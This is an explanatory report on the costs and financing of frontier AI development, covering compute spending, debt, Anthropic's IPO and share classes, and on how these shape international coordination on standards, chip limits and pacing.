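# How capital-intensive AI development changes the actors and incentives in international coordination

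## What frontier AI costs and what states might coordinate on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few organisations build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Above all, these frontier developers need compute, the processing capacity to train models and run them for users. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute now costs so much that few developers can pay for it alone. Lenders, chip suppliers, public shareholders and state investment funds provide much of the money, and each has its own interest in what governments agree about AI.

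Economists call an industry capital-intensive when a firm must spend heavily on equipment and buildings, relative to labour and other costs, before it can make its product. Electricity generation is a standard example. For decades, software required relatively little capital, since a few programmers with ordinary computers could write something worth selling. Frontier AI is also software, but developing it increasingly requires the kind of capital spending that electricity generation does.

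### Four costs that are easy to confuse

Published figures for the cost of a frontier model range from tens of millions of dollars to a projected $100 billion, in large part because they include different things.

The lowest cost figures usually describe the final training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model a company releases. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this run cost about $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This amortised figure covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up by the run, since the chips are used for other work afterwards. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, which is the relevant figure for whether a newcomer could enter the field. The $40 million is closer to what one more model costs a company that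 already has the chips.

Before a final training run, developers run smaller experiments, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. They also found that final runs took about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but a rule that measures a developer's effort by its final run probably misses most of that effort.

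Running finished models for customers (inference) is a separate cost. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for serving customers, based on press reports of the company's own projections. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two uses that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference brings in revenue as it grows, but someone has to finance research computing until it produces a model that can earn money.

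A typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to the model in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that outside lenders committed for chips and buildings, backed by Anthropic's promise to lease them. A contract like this, which binds a developer to pay for computing capacity over several years, is called a compute commitment.

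Adding the four figures together would count some spending twice, because the final run is already part of research computing, and the rent a developer pays for research and inference eventually repays the cost of construction. The figures differ in who carries the risk and when. For example, a lender who finances a data centre in 2026 depends on the developer still having customers in 2031.

### How fast the cost of training has grown

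Most discussion of training costs goes back to the 2024 work by Cottier and colleagues, so its method deserves a closer look. They began with the price of each chip, including its share of the server and the network cables around it. They then assumed that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which newer chips were improving in performance per dollar. After one year a chip retains about 72% of its value. The cost of a run is the value that disappears while the run occupies the chips:

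amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (total chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. If a cluster worth $100 million spends 90 days on one model, the run's share is about $8 million, plus electricity.

The researchers applied this to 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. Cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. The first version of the work, which Cottier and colleagues summarised in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1; the revised paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they also priced training at cloud rental rates, which roughly doubled the cost of individual models but left the growth rate almost unchanged, at 2.5. Excluding Google's in-house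 chips raised the growth rate more, to about threefold a year. Google had never sold those chips, so their cost is itself an estimate.

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large differences in cost. If the cost of a training run starts at $40 million and multiplies by 2.4 each year, it reaches $3.2 billion after five years, about 80 times the starting cost. At 2.0 it grows 32-fold to $1.3 billion, and at 3.1 it grows 286-fold to $11.5 billion. These two rates are the ends of the 95% interval, which is fairly narrow for a single year but produces a ninefold difference in cost over five.

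More recent figures leave it unclear how fast training costs are growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that they are growing 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 estimate. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, in a chart drawn from Epoch's own database, shows that the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which is roughly a doubling each year. The chart tracks record-setting runs rather than the trend across many models, and it can include only runs whose cost someone has estimated. On the chart's evidence, the 2024 projection of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 looks a little early.

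Companies' total spending is easier to see, and it has grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, which has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Cottier and colleagues estimated how much of the full development cost of four models went to capital and how much to people. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, OPT-175B from Meta and Gemini Ultra from Google. Hardware took 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. The staff figure is high partly because it includes equity, and without equity it falls to a third of the total or less. AI chips averaged 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run, and servers, networking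 and electricity made up the rest.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the amortised hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. The number of named contributors also rose, from 25 to 284, and the staff share of costs hardly changed. Model development therefore grew much larger over those years without becoming more capital-intensive relative to labour. The scale of spending determines who can afford to take part, and it is why outside money has come to matter.

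### What states might coordinate on

International coordination means several states, or developers in several states, acting on terms that each accepts because the others do too. Proposals for coordination on AI take four broad forms, whose costs would differ greatly.

Common safety standards with a duty to report incidents are the least demanding option for coordination. They require developers to test their models, let outsiders check the results and promptly tell an authority when something goes wrong. American companies have begun to accept a domestic version. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, under an accord with the Trump administration, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance a month later. These measures cost little compared with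 a compute bill of $10 billion a quarter.

Governments need staff who can judge what developers report, and they must be willing to share some of that information with rival governments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites two precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency's common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents and the International Health Regulations, which require states to pass on warning signals within fixed times. AI incidents are harder to categorize, since a cyberattack can turn into a laboratory safety problem. The United States and China nonetheless agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

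Limits on chips go further and might require a developer to accept a ceiling on the compute it assembles or disclose where its chips are. Chip makers would lose sales, and governments would take on the difficult work of licensing, customs and inspection. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Most existing limits are export controls, which require a licence to supply certain goods or services abroad. The United States imposes these on China without China's agreement.

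Pacing means deliberately slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, usually by agreement and with checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included such measures in the principles for legislation he published in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A developer that slows down delays the revenue from its next model while still paying rent on its data centres. To check compliance, a government has to be able to tell whether a data centre in another country is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

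In a joint project, several states fund and govern one development effort, as governments once did for satellite communications through Intelsat. A private developer would have to share control of its models or work for the project as a contractor. The states would have to raise tens of billions of dollars before seeing any results, and agree in advance on who votes and who may use what the project builds.

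Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is a current example of these ideas reaching diplomacy. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set it out on 30 November 2026 and wants the G20 group of the world's largest economies to agree to it at a summit in Manchester a year later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

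Almost all of this belongs with standards and reporting. None of the four guardrails caps chips, slows training or pools money. But the demand for human control could turn out to be stricter than it sounds. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is right, a government that took the control guardrail literally might have to ask developers to wait. The compact is still a proposal without signatories, and the institute has yet to publish the technical standards meant to give it substance.

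Chatham House, the London think tank, doubts that any such agreement can come in time. It calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions and expects durable rules to emerge, if at all, from a crisis that makes inaction clearly more politically damaging than coordination. It argues that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters). It also argues that smaller states want access to the technology more than rules for it, and that international bodies have little power to enforce rules.

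Chatham House thinks money makes all this worse. It compares an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. The private figure has probably grown since then. Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year. Public spending remains small. America's counterpart to the British institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

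Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the argument only partly. President Trump wrote in September that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 20 November he announced that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would establish "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content or timing. So talks between the two governments are no longer at the standstill that Chatham House describes, but they have produced very little that is binding. Small crises may already be having some of the effect that Chatham House expects from a large one, since Trump was facing criticism over a series of technology outages and Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack on a British ministry.

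Mengesha thinks waiting for a crisis is dangerous because AI failures could be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn as they respond. He argues that preparation is delayed because everyone benefits from it, but the burden falls on the few who must slow down or hold capacity in reserve, so each has a reason to let others go first. He also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players stopped contributing once they no longer knew where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they preferred to cooperate.

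High costs could ease that problem by keeping the number of developers small. Cottier and colleagues suggested in 2024 that coordination on responsible development might be easier with few key players at the frontier. But the same costs have brought in lenders, chip suppliers, landlords and foreign governments, any of whom might press for common rules or resist them. It is unclear whether agreement between states becomes easier or harder when more parties pay for AI.

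## Who pays for frontier AI

By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230, according to PitchBook data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public in 2012, and Uber about $20 billion before its 2019 listing. PitchBook's counts include some investors who bought existing shares from employees or early backers, which brings the developer no new money. Even so, the totals far exceed what any one kind of investor normally puts into a young company, and both developers turned to new funders as their costs grew.

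### Donors, venture firms and cloud companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its donors could not expect a financial return. Anthropic's first backers bought a stake, but they came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses data and analysis to choose its causes. More than 20 venture capital firms turned the company down. Wealthy supporters could get a laboratory started, but few donors could have paid for the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4.

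Venture capital firms buy part of a young company, usually take a seat on its board, and make their money when they sell the stake after a listing or takeover. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. Spark Capital led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, and one of Spark's investors joined Anthropic's board. But most venture funds could not invest enough to keep up. In 2024 Menlo Ventures pooled money from many small investors in a $750 million special-purpose vehicle (a company or fund that exists for a single deal) to invest more in Anthropic. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so $750 million would have covered about fifteen days.

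Cloud companies could afford to invest more, and they could also gain by selling computing power to the developers they funded. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, uses Amazon's quarterly accounts to trace $8 billion that Amazon put into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Amazon also offered a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). Amazon therefore expects to gain from both the rising value of its stake and its sales to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, Anthropic's model, while competing with it.

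The noteholders have made large gains on paper. The notes become more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rises, and Anthropic must record the increase in their value as a loss under accounting rules. Its charges for these notes and similar instruments were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $113 billion in total. These charges account for most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for that half-year. Its operating loss, which excludes them, was $693 million.

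By then the cloud companies were also spending heavily on their own data centres, and developers looked for money outside the technology industry. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest state money, had very large sums available. Several from the Middle East invested in Anthropic, and their governments often want chips and influence as well as profit.

### Going public

Private investment still did not cover what the developers planned to spend. Early in 2026, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* observed that the race had become expensive enough to push even its most powerful players towards the stock market. SpaceX, which had merged with the developer xAI, listed in June. Anthropic followed in November with the largest initial public offering in history, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale totalled $81.3 billion and could reach $93.5 billion if the banks that managed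 it use their option to buy more shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Some of the money went to existing shareholders who sold their own stock. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

Anthropic raised another $26 billion through a private placement, a sale of shares directly to chosen buyers. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from an arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. All seven paid the listing price for non-voting shares, a class held mainly by strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These investors earn money when Anthropic expands its computing capacity, whether they sell to Anthropic or to its suppliers,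 so their investment also helps a customer keep buying. TSMC's board also approved up to $500 million for OpenAI.

Anthropic was raising money well ahead of the bills it expected to pay. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before the listing. Most of that cash arrived in 2026, since the company had only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The proceeds of the listing and the placement brought the total to about $230 billion, The Irish Times reported.

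Public shareholders make money if the share price rises. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at about $97, 17% above the listing price. Reports of the company's value that day ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion. The day's price movements were too small to explain that gap, so the figures were probably based on different share counts. Some of the new owners will have made no judgement about AI, because index funds automatically buy the companies in the index they follow. The research firm Intropic expected these funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Anthropic also offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of the European Union, so many savers outside the United States may now own a little of the company.

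Anthropic has indicated that it will probably not sell more shares for the foreseeable future, because it is closer to making a profit and a listed company can borrow more easily. Its chief executive told CNBC that he hopes it will get an investment-grade rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Lenders are likely to be the next to finance Anthropic's growth, and they have already been financing its suppliers for some time.

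### Paying for $900 billion of compute

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in its prospectus of 2 November, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). Its $230 billion of cash would cover about a quarter of that, leaving about $665 billion to come from other sources.

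Anthropic has a long time to find the money, since the payments run to 2045, and it may be able to cancel some of them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus showed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade. Anthropic would have owed about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. The later total includes more contracts on different terms, so the same percentage may not apply.

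The annual bill is more useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay. Its five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered all the capacity, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. In the first half of the year, roughly 19 cents of each dollar of revenue went on marketing and on fees to partners that resell Claude. If that share holds, the company has this much left for compute each year:

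$68 billion × 0.81 ≈ $55 billion

That is $48 billion less than the five deals will cost, not counting staff pay. Anthropic's cash could cover a shortfall of that size for nearly five years.

Growth could close the gap much sooner. On the same assumptions, revenue of about $127 billion a year, less than double the third-quarter pace, would pay for the five deals. Revenue grew by 46% between the second and third quarters. Anthropic would need more than $127 billion, since it also has to pay salaries and smaller contracts, and competition could force it to cut prices. Still, customers could plausibly cover most of the $665 billion if they keep buying more for several years.

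Customers pay only once a data centre is running, so a supplier usually builds it first, often with borrowed money. SpaceX, for example, agreed to provide Anthropic with computing capacity for up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. In November SpaceX arranged a $32 billion debt deal to fund its access to chips, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). SpaceX is therefore Anthropic's supplier, its competitor through xAI, and a large borrower.

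The missing $665 billion is hard to divide between customers and lenders, because the customers' money eventually repays the loans. If customers spend less than Anthropic hopes, it can pay the rent from its own cash for a while. After that, suppliers and their lenders start to lose money.

OpenAI's long-term obligations were larger, at more than $1.4 trillion in early 2026, according to Axios. But OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially, so outsiders cannot yet compare that figure with its cash and costs in the same way.

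### Lending against chips and buildings

Chips can serve as security for a loan, much as a house does for a mortgage. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. (Augment holds Anthropic shares.) The vehicle would use Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the debt, so Anthropic would get the chips without taking on the loan itself. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could lease or sell the chips to someone else.

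Lenders would not recover much of their money by selling used chips, though. Anthropic leases Google's chips for five years. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip keeps only about a fifth of its value over that time, so the rent has to repay most of the loan. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, was to support the chips' resale value for the lenders who are repaid first. In October, banks and investors announced a larger, $63 billion arrangement to buy processors and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. A month later, Broadcom agreed to buy $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

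Data centres are financed with a wider range of debt. The rating agency S&P tracks 32 deals in North America worth $105.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026). About 58% of the money is project finance, which is repaid from the income of a particular project. Another 26% is asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by income from assets such as leases. The remaining 15% is ordinary company debt.

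Some builders use private credit, borrowing from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Morgan Stanley expected private credit to pay for about $700 billion of data-centre spending between 2026 and 2028, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. Private loans are harder for outsiders to track than public bonds. By November the Bank of England had noticed some of these funds becoming choosier about AI projects because they worried that borrowers might not repay.

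Chip makers and cloud companies also finance their own customers, by investing in them or guaranteeing their debts. Critics call this circular financing because the customer can spend the money on the investor's own products. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has counted 14 such deals since 2023, according to *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* in the Swedish outlet Realtid. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity, with another $650 billion of debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Those promises have value only if customers outside the circle eventually pay for AI. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve thinks such financing might let large companies absorb losses that would otherwise spread through the financial system, although their own exposure could then be "substantially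 larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

Nvidia has tried to bring in outside money on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms that could raise more than $500 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia teams up with financial giants* reports that the platforms will lend to or invest in only data centres that use Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia gets customers who can afford its chips, and the six firms get a long-term investment to offer their own clients. Nvidia hopes the platforms will offer borrowers attractive rates. The memorandums are statements of intent, so the $500 billion is a target rather than money already lent.

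### How much the industry borrows, and from whom

The largest builders are the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the biggest data centres. Morgan Stanley expected in June that four of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, would spend about $700 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). The bank expected this capital expenditure by hyperscalers to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

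Until recently these companies could pay for most of their construction from profits. Together with Oracle, the four sold an average of $28 billion of American corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, then $121 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). In November 2026 the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt over the year. Adding the rest of the AI sector brought the total above the annual borrowing of most governments, including Britain's, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

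The Federal Reserve's broader measure covers all debt connected with advanced computing. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of it by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt now makes up about 31% of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The IMF puts the share at 10%, partly because it counts only hyperscalers and measures their debt against global bond sales. Even the Federal Reserve's total leaves out some private placements, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes.

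Most of what the largest companies have promised to pay does not yet count as debt. The Federal Reserve found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts with guaranteed payments, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. Their ordinary debt was below $1 trillion. The $3 trillion is not directly comparable with that debt, because it includes payments due many years from now at face value, and the companies will owe money on some of the guarantees only if a borrower fails or a chip sells for less than expected.

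It is harder to establish which countries the money comes from. Hyperscalers sold bonds in nine currencies in 2026. Amazon, for example, raised about $37 billion in the American market one day in March and €14.5 billion the next. Morgan Stanley thinks companies use foreign currencies to reach more investors. But a bond's currency is only a rough guide to who is lending, since a Japanese insurer can buy a dollar bond. *Asian and Gulf Capital Is Funding North America's Compute Build* (Whitehead, 2026) describes how banks, pension funds, state funds and insurers from Asia and the Gulf increasingly finance data centres in North America.

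### Few developers, many people exposed

Five hyperscalers run data centres with 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute, according to Epoch AI figures in Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026). Only a few other developers can afford to rent enough capacity to train a frontier model. Meanwhile, a growing number of people and institutions have money at stake. The Federal Reserve expects that mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks may bear losses if the boom ends badly. The largest American banks alone have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre builders, utilities and related borrowers, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

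Governments are exposed to the financial risks of AI even if they have never invested in a developer. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing could be large enough to push up interest rates around the world, as World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reported, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments and households. The Bank also worries that the market for government debt could suffer if AI disappoints, because governments' budget forecasts increasingly assume that AI will make workers more productive.

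A government that wanted to limit frontier training would therefore have few developers to negotiate with, but many of its citizens and banks would have a financial interest in the result, and their interests would differ. Hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 yielded about 5.7% on average in 2026, and a bondholder receives that return whether AI improves quickly or slowly, as long as the borrower can pay, whereas shareholders need growth. Mohit Mittal of the bond manager PIMCO said he would want at least 10% a year from shares if bonds paid 7%, and that a lot would have to go right for hyperscalers' shares to beat 7% over a decade. Lenders might accept slower progress from a developer that could still pay its rent, while shareholders who paid for rapid growth would have more reason to object.

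## What power investors get for their money

Shareholders who object to slower progress can prevent a slowdown only if they have some power over the company. A share normally gives its owner both a claim on profits (cash-flow rights) and a say in decisions (control rights). Companies can allocate these rights in different proportions, and Anthropic has done so to an unusual degree. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, asked for about $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's listing and got roughly half, Hindustan Times reported. At the listing price, $5 billion bought about 60 million shares, a little under half a percent of the company. Those shares carry roughly a quarter of a percent of the votes on most matters, and no vote on who fills most of the board seats.

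Besides voting, an investor might influence a company by holding a board seat, writing conditions into a loan, supplying something the company can't easily buy elsewhere, refusing to fund it again, or criticising it in public.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes for the listing:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
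| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

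Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so anyone who bought Google's or Nvidia's shares could get voting rights that the seller didn't have.

The founders' share has no fixed number of votes. The company recalculates its weight for each ballot, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If the Class A shares carry V votes in total, the founders' share carries:

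V × (0.501 ÷ 0.499) ≈ 1.004 V

Anthropic can therefore sell any number of new Class A shares without weakening the founders' control. Each founder owns an estimated 1.3% of the company, according to Business Standard, and has one vote on how to use the special share. Any four of the seven can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so people who together own about 5% of the equity can outvote everyone else. Public investors have real voting power only if the founders cannot reach a majority, because the special share then generally follows the split among Class A voters.

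The Long-Term Benefit Trust controls four of the seven board seats. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not much like an AI safety body. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three directors, who include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

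This arrangement can end. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A shareholders would then choose the three directors the trust does not choose. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders would need several annual meetings to replace them all.

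### Who could commit Anthropic to a slowdown

The board, or executives with its support, would normally decide whether to join an agreement on pacing. The four directors the trust elects could approve one even if the founders and every outside shareholder objected. If those directors refused, the trust could replace them. The trust itself could not sign the agreement or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the new directors could.

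Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Before the listing, the charter let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without its trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers described this power as a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use it when humanity really was at risk, but their prediction is untested. The power to override the trust now seems to rest mainly with people who work at Anthropic, rather than with its investors.

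Outside investors have also lost some power on the board, where they no longer have a seat of their own. Before the listing, certain decisions needed either the consent of a director elected by preferred stockholders or the support of 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the board, so they needed at least one more vote on those matters.

A shareholder who sued Anthropic to stop a pause in AI development would probably have a weak case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the company's stated mission and the interests of people it affects. Fried and Reiter find that this requirement barely limits how much profit directors may give up. The requirement doesn't oblige them to pause either, since they could weigh the same interests and decide to continue.

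The founders already say they want a coordinated slowdown. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX echoed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's IPO filing that the company would unilaterally accept outside evaluators on the inside, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts that in February the company had dropped a commitment to pause independently if its safety measures were inadequate.

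Competition would explain that position even without pressure from investors. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers would probably leave if Anthropic stopped releasing models while its rivals continued, but they would have fewer reasons to switch if everyone stopped.

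Governments could also write an agreement into law, which would bind Anthropic without its board's consent. Investors could still resist through the company's lobbying. Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Shareholders would struggle to change the company's lobbying policy by voting, because the founders' 50.1% also applies to shareholder proposals.

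### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's investors have even less formal power over a pause than Anthropic's investors had before its listing. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the operating company but can appoint and remove every director, according to Fried and Reiter's account from May 2026. Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the directors in any twelve months, and only with the votes of two-thirds of the remaining shares. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not profit.

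In principle, then, the Foundation could commit OpenAI to a pacing agreement that cost its investors a great deal. But the Foundation owns more than a quarter of the company, so it would also lose money that it could spend on causes its directors choose. Fried and Reiter think those directors may be tempted to put growth first. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the staff or political strength to do so effectively.

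Control of Meta is much simpler. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds most of a class of shares with ten votes each. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with less than 15% of the stock, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they all agreed. The same shares give him his votes and his stake in Meta's profits, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them. Anthropic's founders keep their 50.1% when they sell ordinary shares, although a founder who sells too many can lose the right to take part in the vote.

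This concentration of power could make it easier or harder for a government to negotiate a slowdown. Zuckerberg could commit Meta without worrying that shareholders would vote him out. He could also refuse, and the government would gain nothing by persuading the outside shareholders who own most of the company. At Anthropic, the government would need to persuade the trust's directors and dissuade enough of the founders and staff from overruling them.

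### Influence without votes

The best evidence that formal control can fail comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, which it had the authority to do. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. The board reinstated him after five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. None of these parties controlled the board. They succeeded largely because the employees could credibly threaten to leave together for Microsoft.

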